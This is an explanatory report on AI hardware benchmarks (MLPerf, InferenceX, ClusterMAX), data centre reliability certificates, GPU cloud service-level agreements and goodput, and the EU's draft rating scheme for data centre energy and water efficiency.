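*MLPerf Power* (2024), by engineers and researchers from more than 20 organisations, gives the fullest account of the method, which is meant to apply the same principles to everything from sensors that draw microwatts to clusters that draw megawatts. Using 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, all running MLPerf tasks, the paper found mainly that performance, complexity and energy efficiency trade off against one another, so the fastest system need not be the most efficient. MLCommons lists eleven requirements behind the method, including that testers account for equipment shared between machines and use a physical meter "where feasible".

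That qualification matters for large clusters, where no single plug powers the whole job. Firmus, an Australian data centre company, submitted power data to Training v4.0 in 2024. Firmus' *Global leadership* describes metering each server at the power shelves of its cooling racks, as far upstream as the company could. Other members then reviewed the readings along with the scores.

Two years later, there is little sign that the practice has spread. MLCommons' release for the June 2026 training round gives the number of submitters, systems, chips and host processors. It mentions energy efficiency as one of the suite's aims, but gives neither power results nor the number of entries that included them.

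MLCommons does not let companies advertise efficiency they haven't measured. Its guidelines forbid submitters to publish per-watt comparisons based on a chip's rated power or any other substitute for power measured by the MLPerf method, so an entry without that measurement gets no efficiency figure.

A recent Nvidia claim may break this rule. The company advertises that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of its predecessor, the GB300, on MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test of AI services. The arithmetic is correct, since Vera Rubin's 41,414 tokens per second at 100.89 kW is about 410 per kilowatt, and the GB300's 2,210 at 60 kW is about 37. But NVIDIA (2026) describes the power figures as "provisioned power", which normally means the power set aside for a machine rather than the power it draws, while the footnote calls them "operating power". The guidelines as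 they stood in November 2025 allow the comparison only if Nvidia metered both systems by the MLPerf method, though MLCommons may since have made a different rule for Endpoints.

### SPEC and SemiAnalysis

SPEC measures efficiency differently. Its SERT suite runs small artificial programs that exercise the processor, memory and storage separately, and records power at several levels of load, including the partial loads at which many servers usually run. According to SPEC's *SERT runrules*, government energy programmes contributed their requirements to the design, and the software produces files that a manufacturer can send straight to a certification scheme. This makes SERT easier for regulators to use than MLPerf, but its small programs don't resemble the training of a language model.

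SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, runs a benchmark called InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX) without a committee of submitters. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced a new open-source test for it, based on AI agents that write software. Such agents make many requests in a row and carry a growing history, up to a million tokens in this test.

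The workload comes from real sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, whose users agreed to share them. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published traces leave out the prompts and code but record each request's length, its timing, and how much earlier text it repeats. Testers replay that pattern on different hardware. For each point on the resulting curves, readers can open eleven charts showing what the system was doing.

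This gives the tested companies less say over the result than MLPerf does, and relies more on one firm's judgement. The replay also mainly tests speed, whereas Endpoints checks quality too, by requiring submitters to show that the model behind the service still solves real software problems.

### Tuning for the test

Vendors tune for MLPerf, and the gains are large. Nutanix cites an analysis by Steve McDowell of NAND Research, who found that Nvidia's GB300 systems processed 2.77 times as much per chip on one reasoning test in April 2026 as on their debut six months earlier. Nearly all of the gain came from software. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that by September, Nvidia had gained up to another 1.6 times on some tests.

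Kanter replies that customers get this software too, and that a benchmark should show them the improvement. The rules partly support him, since an "available" entry has to use software that is available to others. Similarly, SemiAnalysis's partners contributed more than 50 improvements to public software while working on AgentX, and these also benefit people who never look at a benchmark.

It is less clear how much of the gain carries over to other models. A vendor knows the test model months ahead and can assign a team of specialists to it. A hospital that runs its own model on the same chips has no such team, and no MLPerf score shows how much slower its system will be. MLCommons' main defence against this is to keep changing the tasks.

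Another limit of MLPerf Training is that it measures the speed of a healthy cluster, not its goodput. A four-minute test will usually finish before anything breaks. Nvidia's four-minute run used about 68 chip-hours, while the 58-day job in the first section's example needs almost seven million.

### Companies that stay away

Companies choose whether to enter MLPerf and which tests to run. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reported that Google entered its own chips in the April 2025 inference round but not in the next one, and kept its newest chip, Ironwood, out of the round after that. AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test in April 2026 and told Key Context it would submit later. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* described the April results as only partly comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel had used different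 configurations, models and scenarios.

Some of the gaps have since closed. AMD entered the DeepSeek-R1 test in September and came first in both scenarios, although it used 512 chips and Nvidia's largest systems had 288. Google (2026) published ten results in November's training round, on both Ironwood and Nvidia chips. MLCommons generally addresses such gaps by making entry easier, with smaller tests such as GPT-OSS 20B and, for Endpoints, submissions at any time of year.

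A bigger problem than absence is that the rules let submitters see everyone's scores on the first day and withdraw some or all of their own until the Wednesday of the third week. A company that finds itself last can leave without the public learning that it took part. Withdrawal has a legitimate use, since a company may discover a fault it cannot fix in time. But it probably makes the field look better in the published tables than it is, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

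### Rented services

Most customers rent chips by the hour or pay a company to run a model for them, rather than owning the machines in these tables. The speed they get therefore also depends on the provider's network, scheduling software and other customers. The older inference test ran the query generator on the same system as the model, so it could not easily measure a service from outside.

MLCommons has responded in two ways. The number of cloud systems in the training suite more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026. In March 2026 it also introduced Endpoints, in which a small program sends requests to any service with a web address and records the replies. MLCommons (2026) presents this as a way to test a managed cloud service and a company's own servers on equal terms. AMD, one of the five companies that supplied the first results, also helped write the workloads and rules.

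Endpoints reports a curve instead of a single score, because a service can handle many users slowly or a few users fast. Submitters measure at least seven points at different loads. The chart connects the points with steps instead of a smooth line, which would suggest speeds that nobody had measured. Kanter says this prevents companies from misstating performance by 20% to 30%.

One result shows why the curve is needed. In July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported 441,740 tokens per second from 68 Nvidia chips running DeepSeek-R1. It was serving 16,384 requests at once, so each received about 27 tokens per second, and one request in twenty waited more than 5.77 seconds for its first token. That may suit a company summarising documents overnight, but a programmer waiting for an answer would want a point on the curve with faster responses.

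CoreWeave says it ran the test on a standard production cluster, with the same network, storage and scheduler that customers use. A test on such a cluster is better evidence about a rented service than a test on a laboratory machine. Still, CoreWeave chose which rack to test and when, and its customers may not get 68 chips to themselves.

Rolling submission also means that results can be published before peer review, whereas in the older suites rivals finish their review before anyone outside sees the results. MLCommons promised to keep peer review and audits "fully intact", and the GB300 figures above are verified. But Nvidia labels the Vera Rubin figures provisional, pending peer review, and it built an advertising campaign on them a week after they appeared.

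The most convincing check would come from customers. Anyone can use the Endpoints program to test a service they rent, at a busy hour they choose. Those who are not members or test partners must call the result unverified and wait until two weeks after MLCommons' official publication for that version before publishing it. The test measures speed only while the service is running. The frequency of outages and what the provider owes for them are left to the contract.

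## The case for leaving uptime to contracts and private certificates

Supporters of contracts think they are the right place for reliability terms, because customers need very different amounts of reliability.

The chip time lost to a failure depends mostly on how many chips share a job. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that failures waste 6% to 21% of chip time when one model trains on 4,096 chips, but less than 1% when each job uses only 64. A mandatory uptime figure strict enough for customers with the larger jobs would make customers with the smaller ones pay for spare machines they hardly need.

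A contract also lets the two sides agree on what the provider owes when service fails. A provider that owes money for lost hours has a reason to keep adding spares until they cost more than the outages they prevent, and it knows both costs better than a committee does. Providers can also offer new kinds of guarantee quickly. According to Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026), a software company now guarantees the uptime of training itself, and it did not have to wait for a standards body to define training uptime.

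Few customers can inspect a provider's generators before they sign. Private certificates are meant to do that for them.

### What a Tier certificate covers

The Uptime Institute has graded the power and cooling of data centres since the mid-1990s. Its four Tiers differ as follows.

| Tier | What the site has | Planned maintenance | A single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A dedicated room, UPS, cooling and a generator | Shuts the site down | Affects the site |
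| II | Spare power and cooling equipment | Shuts the site down | May affect the site, and will if a distribution path fails |
| III | A second path for power and cooling | No effect | May affect the site |
| IV | Systems that contain a fault before it reaches the computers | No effect | No effect |

The Tier standard specifies the results a site must achieve and leaves the engineering to the owner. A higher Tier costs more, and Uptime Institute (2021) advises owners that Tier IV is not always better than Tier II, because a site's applications may not justify the expense.

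Uptime Institute writes the standard and is the only organisation that certifies sites against it, but site owners have had some influence. Mission Critical's *The Uptime Institute’s Owners Advisory Committee Provides First Recommended Enhancements* reported that a committee of 29 owners voted in 2010 to require at least 12 hours of generator fuel, and that the company adopted the change.

Certification has three stages. Consultants first review the design documents for a certificate that lasts two years. They then visit the finished building and watch tests that include cutting the power. A third certificate covers staffing, training and maintenance. The second stage matters because, according to Uptime Institute, builders carry out more than 85% of designs incorrectly. The company sells the inspections that find such errors, so the figure deserves some caution, but a buyer should still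 ask which of the three certificates a site holds. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* reports over 4,000 awards, but one site can hold several.

Sellers often attach a percentage to each Tier. HPE's *Data Center Tiers*, for example, gives Tier IV an expected uptime of 99.995%, or 26.3 minutes of downtime a year. The standard contains no such figures. Uptime Institute removed every reference to expected downtime in 2009, on the grounds that the way people run a site can affect its availability as much as the design does. Even the old percentage was never a promise for any one year. Turner, in *Tier Classification*, an older Uptime white paper, explains 99.995% as a five-year average, equivalent to four perfect years and one at 99.954%, which is about one four-hour outage. (Those five years actually average 99.991%.)

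Data Center Knowledge's *Uptime to Form Tier Advisory Group* (2009) found that far more operators described themselves by Tier than held a certificate, often in ways that were hard to verify. Switch, a data centre company, advertises a "Tier 5" standard that it created. Amazon's cloud business is more careful. In AWS's *Uptime Institute Tiers*, it says that it generally designs its sites so that maintenance does not interrupt them, which is the central requirement of Tier III, but that it has chosen not to have a certified Tier.

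### TIA-942

The main alternative is ANSI/TIA-942, a standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American industry body. It also has four levels, and the top two resemble Uptime's. According to TIA (2024), operators can maintain a Rated-3 site without shutting it down, and a Rated-4 site keeps running after a single failure.

TIA's standard covers more of the building, including cabling, location, fire safety and physical security, and its higher ratings require better security. Uptime's Tiers prescribe no security measures, as Uptime Institute's *Tier Myths and Misconceptions* points out, so even a Tier IV site need not have a fence.

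Uptime both writes its standard and sells the audits, while TIA also separates these roles. A TIA committee drafts the standard by consensus, with operators, designers and manufacturers taking part, and separate licensed companies carry out the audits. But anyone can download Uptime's standard for free after accepting a short agreement, while a reseller charged 521 euros for TIA's *Telecommunications Infrastructure Standard for Data Centers* (2017), the edition before the current one.

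TIA once called its levels Tiers too. It later dropped the word but left the requirements unchanged, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *TIA to remove the word ‘Tier’ from its 942 Data Center standards*.

TIA (2026) counts over 1,000 certifications in more than 800 data centres. In March 2026 it announced an addendum for AI, covering dense cabling, electrical systems and liquid cooling, which it plans to publish in mid-2027.

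Neither scheme covers the servers. A site can keep its power on all year while chips inside it fail every day, and the customer's only recourse for those failures is the service level agreement.

### Three contracts for AI computing

NVIDIA rents out clusters of its own machines as DGX Cloud. Google's Cloud Run runs a customer's program on demand, with AI chips attached if needed. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, rents virtual servers with AI chips, which it calls GPU Droplets. The table compares the three companies' published terms, which for Google are the *Cloud Run Service Level Agreement (SLA)*.

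| | NVIDIA DGX Cloud | Google Cloud Run with AI chips | DigitalOcean GPU Droplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly promise | 99% for the service, 95% of the agreed capacity | 99.95% with a backup zone, 99.5% without (most regions) | 99.5% for each server |
| What counts as down | Customers cannot log in, launch jobs or reach data; or machines are missing | More than 1% of requests return server errors | The server has no outside connection |
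| Shortest gap counted | 15 minutes for the service, 60 for capacity | 1 minute | 5-minute intervals |
| Maintenance | Excluded, even if unplanned | Not among the listed exclusions | Excluded |
| Who decides | NVIDIA, from its monitoring and customers' reports | Google, from its own records, if there is a dispute | DigitalOcean |
| Customer's deadline | Claim within two months | Claim within 30 days, with log files | Report within 24 hours, claim within three months |
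| Credit | The time lost, rounded up to a day | 10% to 50% of the service's monthly bill | 10% to 50% of the server's monthly bill |

ISO/IEC 19086 offers a common vocabulary for such terms, yet the three companies still count different events.

If everything went down for 40 hours in a 30-day month, for a reason that no exclusion covers, uptime would be 94.4%. Google would owe a credit of 50% of the month's bill, and DigitalOcean would owe 25%. NVIDIA would owe two days' credit, or just under 7%. All three give only credit towards future use, and DigitalOcean's expires after 90 days.

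DigitalOcean also promises more uptime than it backs with credits. It promises 99.5%, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime a month, but owes no credit until uptime falls below 99%, or about 7.3 hours of downtime. A customer whose server is down for five hours in a month therefore gets no credit, even though the company missed its promise.

NVIDIA's promise on capacity comes closest to what a training customer needs because it counts the machines delivered, but it averages them over the month. In the first section's example of 625 machines, NVIDIA could leave 31 missing all month and still deliver 95%, yet a job that needed every machine would never start. Shortfalls under an hour do not count, so a machine could drop out for 50 minutes several times a day without affecting the figure.

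None of the three companies promises a level of throughput, so here too a chip running at half speed does not by itself count as downtime. NVIDIA does treat a substantial drop in performance as a critical incident and aims to find a resolution within 24 hours, but it says it may not always meet that target.

These are standard terms, and a large customer can ask for others. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) advises renters to have specific network security settings written into their main contract. A customer with enough money at stake could ask for limits on interruptions in the same way.

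### Why uptime misleads for large jobs

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, or 2,048 servers with eight chips each. If each server were up 99.9% of the time, all 2,048 would be up together only about 13% of the time, compared with 54% for the 625 machines in the first section's example. Spare servers make such a job possible, but the customer still needs to know how often it will have to use them.

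An uptime percentage does not show how often a server fails. A server that fails once a month for 44 minutes has an uptime of 99.9%, and so does one that fails once in ten months for a little over seven hours. With 2,048 servers of the first kind, one fails every 21 minutes on average. With the second kind, the average is three and a half hours, long enough for a job with spare servers to make good progress between failures. The buyer of a single server might prefer the short outages.

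Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 is still the best public record of a real job of this size. Over 54 days, the company logged 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. It traced roughly 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training made progress more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes of training time. In work presented in 2025, Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, studied 11 months of records from two research clusters with older chips. They projected a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 chips.

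Newer public evidence is thinner. Llama 3's record works out to one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. For current clusters, Nanos and colleagues assume one failure per 25,000 chip-hours at good providers and one per 15,000 at weaker ones. Newer machines may fail more often, or the difference may only reflect how failures were counted. Nanos and colleagues base their assumptions on hands-on tests and customer interviews, and they ask readers to send in failure data, even "intuition on past experience". The providers have the logs, but the contracts above do not require them to publish any failure rate.

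Even with the logs, it can be hard to say when a failure began. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update across a large fleet that stopped automatically after too many machines restarted badly. A known hardware fault had already left those machines stuck for hours, but the update looked like the cause because the restart made the fault visible. Under a contract that excludes maintenance, the customer's credit could depend on whether the provider attributed the failure to the update or to the earlier fault.

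### Goodput

*A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, by Prabhudev and Ketkar, defines goodput as the useful work done per unit of time, rather than as a share of chip time. It lists goodput and the mean time between interruptions among the main measures that Google Cloud uses for the health of its AI systems. Google does not promise either measure in its Cloud Run terms.

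Training programs save their progress at intervals, in files called checkpoints. When a machine fails, the job usually stops, returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Nanos and colleagues calculate the loss for a job with a spare machine ready as follows:

chip-hours lost per failure = (time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + time to restart) × chips in the job + time to replace the machine × chips in that machine

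goodput = 1 − (chip-hours lost ÷ chip-hours rented)

The formula uses half the interval because a failure falls, on average, midway between two checkpoints. Without a spare, the whole job also waits for the repair, which can take days.

At the failure rate that Nanos and colleagues assume for good providers, something in the 5,000-chip job fails every five hours. If the job saves its progress hourly, the provider takes 15 minutes to notice a failure and a restart takes 10 minutes, then the whole job loses 55 minutes per failure on average, and goodput is about 82%. Yet each eight-chip machine fails only once in 3,125 hours. If the provider replaces it 15 minutes after noticing the failure, the machine's uptime is 99.98%, well above any promise in the table.

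The credits bear little relation to such a loss. At $4 per chip-hour, the price in Nanos and colleagues' example of a large training cluster, those 55 minutes cost the customer about $18,000. Under DigitalOcean's terms, a half-hour outage of one machine earns no credit. This undercuts the claim that contracts put a price on failure, since the standard ones base credits on the failed server and not on the thousands of chips waiting for it.

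Providers can fairly decline to promise goodput because the customer controls part of it, and a guarantee would make them cover losses caused by the customer's programming. If the job in the example saved its progress every ten minutes, the loss from failures would fall from 18% to 10%. But each save can pause the job. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* puts the pause at up to a minute with fast storage, and a one-minute pause every ten minutes would cancel the whole gain.

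The 6% to 21% range for large training jobs has the same problem. Nanos and colleagues assume that the best provider's customer runs software that moves work off a failing machine without stopping the job. They assume that the weakest provider has more failures and takes an hour to notice each one, and that its customer restarts from checkpoints. Part of the gap therefore comes from software that a customer might buy separately.

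Spare capacity also costs money. Experienced providers told Nanos and colleagues that they keep 2% to 6% of their machines in reserve. Prabhudev and Ketkar write that companies can end up buying 10% to 20% more hardware than they need. A contract could usefully state who pays for the spares and how quickly one must take over. The public terms of NVIDIA, Google and DigitalOcean set no deadline for a replacement.

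### What surveys and ratings add

In Uptime Institute's 2021 survey of nearly 1,000 data center operators, more than 75% said their most recent outage had been preventable. The company also attributed over 70% of all downtime to human error. These figures predate most of today's AI clusters, and the operators were judging their own failures, but they support the decision to drop downtime percentages from the Tiers. They also help Uptime Institute sell its certificate for operations.

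The most detailed outside assessment of the clusters themselves is ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis' rating of companies that rent out AI chips. SemiAnalysis staff test the clusters and interview customers, then grade each provider on ten criteria, including reliability, security, support and price.

| Edition | Providers rated | Providers tracked | Customers interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2025) | 26 | 169 | Number not given |
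| 2.0 (November 2025) | 84 | 209 | More than 140 |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | 77 | 323 | More than 200 |

*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) gives the figures for the first two editions, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) gives those for the third. Only 19 providers earned a medal in the latest edition. CoreWeave and Nebius have the top grade, Platinum.

The tests find faults that a customer would struggle to spot before signing, including two that would not show up in a monthly uptime figure. In autumn 2025, the testers simulated a hardware failure at one provider, Ori, and got neither an alert nor a replacement machine in 18 hours. At FPT, a Vietnamese provider, wrong network settings let them see every other customer's connections.

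A ClusterMAX grade is the judgement of one firm, SemiAnalysis, and a short test cannot establish how often a cluster fails over a year. SemiAnalysis says that its pay does not depend on the ratings, though it also sells research on the same market. The grades can change quickly. In April 2026, the firm used Crusoe as one of its examples of a Gold provider in a cost comparison that assumed a three-year contract, and by September Crusoe had dropped to Bronze.

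### Can small buyers rely on this?

A start-up that rents a few dozen chips usually has to accept the standard terms, and in a dispute it depends on the provider's records. Defenders of contracts reply that the start-up does not need to negotiate, because providers have to compete for its business and ratings show customers which ones are unreliable.

The competition argument was convincing in March 2025, when Patel and colleagues described a "buyers' market" with more than 100 providers. Over the next eighteen months the number of providers that SemiAnalysis tracked rose from 169 to 323, but Nanos and colleagues wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero" and that Nebius could charge "seller's prices". A customer who cannot find chips elsewhere is unlikely to leave over a poor service credit.

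Ratings probably still have some effect. CoreWeave issued a press release about its Platinum grade, so it evidently expects buyers to care. Google Cloud rose from Bronze in the first edition to Gold in the third, although SemiAnalysis had noted that Google was already trying to improve. But a poor grade does less damage when a provider can rent out every chip anyway.

Small buyers also lose less from outages. For a customer that runs finished models on single eight-chip servers, Nanos and colleagues estimate that a weaker provider's extra failures add only about 0.5% to the total cost, even when each repair takes eight hours. Mid-sized customers are probably in the worst position, since they run one job across a thousand chips or more but spend too little to negotiate their own terms.

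## The case for measures set by governments

People who favour binding rules argue that sellers, buyers and committees staffed mostly by industry should not decide alone how to measure a data centre's energy and water use, because others share the supply. A household may draw water from the same river, and a factory may be waiting for a grid connection that the data centre got first. Neither has a contract with the operator, so neither receives the service credits that compensate customers for lost computing time.

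The European Commission estimates that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, or 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and their use is projected to reach 945 TWh by 2030. Because data centres cluster, they strain some grids more than these totals suggest. In Ireland, they used about a fifth of metered electricity in 2023.

An operator pays its own electricity bill, so it has a reason to lower its PUE even without a law. It has less reason to save water, which is usually cheap even where it is scarce, and the operators with the worst figures have the least reason to publish them. The voluntary schemes all let such operators opt out. Nobody has to use the ISO/IEC standard for PUE, and most MLPerf entrants can skip the power measurements. More than 120 operators and associations have joined the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, the industry's own European scheme, but membership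 is optional.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee complete data. According to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, only about a third of operators had submitted complete data under the EU's mandatory scheme. But a government can take enforcement action against an operator that fails to report, while a voluntary scheme can do little more than expel it.

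### From the directive to the rating scheme

The EU's rules start with the Energy Efficiency Directive of 13 September 2023. It requires member states to make data centre operators publish information on energy performance, and the Commission to build a European database. It also allows the Commission to create a common rating scheme by delegated regulation. The Commission writes this kind of regulation itself, and Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) can block it but not amend it.

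The European Commission split the work into two regulations, one for collecting data and one for turning it into ratings. It circulated the first, *Commission Delegated Regulation on the first phase of the establishment* (2023), in December 2023. It adopted this as Regulation 2024/1364 in March 2024, requiring sites of 500 kW or more to report. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, and each report covers the previous calendar year.

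For the second regulation, the Commission hired consultants, who worked from January to November 2025. They held four workshops with about 150 participants each, ran two surveys that drew 105 and 145 replies, and interviewed 14 stakeholders. The Commission published the draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), on 26 March 2026. According to the draft, the rating thresholds came from an analysis of the first year's reports, together with existing laws and standards. This was probably a weak basis for the thresholds, because so many of the reports were incomplete.

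A four-week call for feedback followed. The Commission had planned to present the scheme on 3 June but postponed it because of a dispute over nuclear power, according to two industry representatives cited in *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026). A revised draft came out on 2 July, and the final version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), came out on 21 September.

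The Commission has adopted the scheme, but in the first days of December 2026 it is probably not yet in force. Parliament and the Council had two months to object before it could take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Counting from the day of adoption, that period ended on 21 November, although either institution could have extended it by another two months. There is no report that either objected. The regulation then has to appear in the EU's Official Journal and takes effect 20 days later, so on the usual timetable it could not be in force before about 11 December.

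The first labels are due in August 2027, three years and eleven months after the directive. ISO/IEC took three years and eight months to revise their PUE standard, so governments have no obvious advantage in speed.

### How the database produces a label

The March draft describes the procedure most fully. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, lists the changes made in July. Some details may have changed again before September.

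An operator reports its data to the European database, directly or through a national scheme. The database checks the entries for obvious errors and shows warnings. National authorities then have until 15 August to examine their country's reports and confirm that reporting is complete. On that date the database calculates the site's PUE and WUE, assigns a class from A to G for each, and generates an electronic label that is valid for a year. The operator does not apply for the label and cannot design its own version. If a country is late, last year's label stays valid until the country finishes, or until 31 December at the latest.

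The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), published with the March draft, set these classes. Linklaters reports that the July draft left them unchanged.

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less | 0.1 or less |
| B | over 1.15, up to 1.25 | over 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | over 1.25, up to 1.35 | over 0.2, up to 0.4 |
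| D | over 1.35, up to 1.5 | over 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | over 1.5, up to 1.7 | over 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | over 1.7, up to 1.9 | over 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | over 1.9 | over 1.0 |

The Commission estimates the average European PUE at 1.6, which is class E. It calculates that a site that lowers its PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by 25% (1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75). That holds only if the servers' energy use stays the same.

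The label also gives the site's name, operator, region, size category and opening date. It shows how much of the site's energy is renewable, whether the site helps to stabilise the grid (for example by cutting its demand at peak times), and whether it is equipped to supply waste heat to others. None of this affects the two classes, which the scheme does not combine into an overall grade.

Smaller sites and data centres still under construction can join voluntarily. Those under construction report the values they expect to reach after two years of operation. ISO/IEC would call a PUE figure of this kind a "designed PUE". A developer could therefore show investors a class A label for a data centre that is not yet operating, though the label would have to carry the word "DESIGN" in place of an opening date.

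### Rating the example site

The site in the first section has a PUE of 1.2, so it gets a B for energy. If all the water it takes in is fresh, its WUE is 1.71 and it gets a G for water. The ISO/IEC formula would give 1.14, which is still a G.

Suppose the operator replaces evaporative cooling with chillers, which use more electricity. If its water intake falls from 150,000 to 8,000 cubic metres a year and its total power rises from 12 to 13 MW, its WUE drops to 0.09 and its PUE rises to 1.3. On the label, its WUE grade improves from G to A and its PUE grade worsens from B to C. Readers of the label must judge which result is better, and that depends on whether the district is shorter of water or of electricity.

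The 2024 regulation bases WUE on all the water a site takes in, but the Commission's March draft counts only fresh water, which it defines by its low salt content "regardless of its origin", unless national law has another definition. A site cooled with seawater would therefore score well. A site that uses treated waste water, which is also low in salt, would apparently score no better than one that takes the same amount from a river, even though using waste water leaves more in the river for others.

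The March draft also contains a mistake in its formula for WUE, which divides cubic metres by kilowatt-hours, whereas the 2024 regulation uses megawatt-hours. Read literally, the formula would give the example site a WUE of 0.0017 and put it in class A, along with practically every other data centre in Europe. Linklaters gives the thresholds in litres per kilowatt-hour, which is clearly what the Commission meant. A mistake like this in a regulation can affect a whole continent rather than just one company's customers. But the Commission published the draft six months before adoption, so outsiders had time to find it.

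### Where the meter goes

The 2024 regulation requires operators to measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Only a site without a UPS may measure at the power distribution units, which are closer to the servers, or at another point it specifies. The March draft kept this rule. According to Linklaters, the July draft moves the measurement point to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

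Moving the meter from the UPS to the rack raises a site's PUE, although Linklaters expects the change to produce better PUE values. A meter at the rack no longer counts cable losses as IT energy, so the example site's PUE rises from 1.18 to 1.20, which keeps it in class B. A site that drew 11.7 MW in total for the same servers would go from 1.147 to 1.17, and so fall from class A to class B without using any more energy.

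Rack-level metering is still the better rule because it correctly counts cable losses as overhead. It matters most at the top of the scale, because the class A limit of 1.15 is also the value at which ISO/IEC start to recommend metering closer to the servers. However, a site's figures from before and after the change will not be comparable, and some sites will need new meters.

The EU also departs from the international standard on waste heat. Under ISO/IEC's rules, the electricity a site uses to export its heat raises its PUE. Under the March draft, operators would subtract any energy they use to raise the temperature of heat that others then use. If 0.5 MW of the example site's 12 MW ran a heat pump for a district heating network, the site's PUE would be 1.20 under ISO/IEC's method and 11.5 ÷ 10 = 1.15 under the EU's, which is low enough for class A.

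That gives operators a reason to supply heat to their neighbours, which a government may well want to encourage. The Brussels Times reports that reusing about half of the waste heat from Europe's data centres would match the heating demand of some four million households. But this way of calculating PUE makes it less useful as a plain measure of overhead, and a company with sites in Europe and Asia will have to calculate it twice, which is the divergence that ISO/IEC's own subcommittee fears.

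### Renewable and nuclear power

Under the EU rules, a data centre can run on renewable power by generating it on site, buying it from a particular producer under a long-term contract, or buying guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin is a certificate that a producer somewhere fed one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity into the grid. A data centre can buy it separately from the electricity.

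Where the national system allowed it, the March draft required these certificates to cover power generated in the same 15-minute period and electricity price zone in which the data centre used it. It also required the power plant to be no more than ten years old. Contracts in place by 15 May 2026 were exempt until they ended or came up for renewal.

The July draft relaxed this. According to Linklaters, the basic indicator now accepts certificates from any zone connected to the data centre's own, and the times of generation and use need not match. A French site could cover its use on a winter night with certificates for Spanish solar power generated at noon in summer. The stricter test remains as a separate indicator for new plants. Two days after the adoption, Mereu (2026) criticised the scheme's treatment of green certificates in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*,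 so the July revision evidently did not end the dispute. Showing both figures is a reasonable compromise as long as readers know the difference. The Commission plans to explain the types of renewable energy in a document accompanying every label, but most people who see the label will probably not open it.

The same draft settled the dispute that had delayed the scheme in June. It added a "low-emission" factor that counts nuclear power alongside renewables, and listed the nuclear figures separately on the label. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* reported that geothermal energy could be included too. Whether nuclear power deserves credit on a public label is a political question, not a technical one like how to meter a megawatt-hour. Standards committees rarely face this kind of question, and governments have a better claim to decide it than engineers or suppliers do.

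### Who checks the figures

Neither draft requires an independent audit. Operators must use "reliable, accurate and reproducible" methods, and the 2024 regulation requires them to keep records of their meters and measuring points for at least ten years. They can also report that an outside certifier has checked their procedures, but this check is optional. Beyond the database's automatic checks, checking depends on national authorities, which have three months between the operators' deadline and the labels under the March draft.

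The Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires heavy energy users to carry out energy audits or run an energy management system. These are meant to find savings and do not certify the figures behind a label. *Too Big to Ignore*, an overview by the law firm Travers Smith, places both the reporting and audit duties at the lighter end of regulation.

The Commission could add auditing later. The March draft listed it among the options for a first review by March 2029, and in July the Commission brought the review forward to the end of 2028. At that review it may also consider a single combined score and indicators for the efficiency of the IT equipment. By then the database will have issued labels twice, in August 2027 and August 2028. Until a review changes the rules, an operator that reports class A figures will receive a class A label unless someone objects.

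### Climate and engineering

Operators object more to the scheme's design than to having a scheme. *Beware unintended consequences* (Alsop, 2026) reports that the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact supported both the concept and the drafting throughout, but complained in May that the Commission had not clearly heard its advice in key areas. On the day of adoption, Peters announced the Computer and Communications Industry Association's blunter view that the scheme overlooks engineering and geography.

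The geographic complaint is that the scale applies the same thresholds to identical buildings in Seville and Stockholm, although they need different amounts of cooling. The operator in Seville can use more electricity and accept a worse PUE class, or evaporate more water and accept a worse WUE class.

The engineering complaint is that some overhead does not shrink with the workload. Suppose a site's cooling and electrical systems use a fixed 1 MW, plus 0.1 MW for each megawatt of IT load. At 10 MW of IT load, the overhead is 2 MW and the PUE is 1.2, class B. At 3 MW, perhaps because customers have not yet moved in, the same equipment has an overhead of 1.3 MW and a PUE of 1.43, class D. Extra backup machinery has a similar effect, so an operator that designs for high reliability may receive a lower class.

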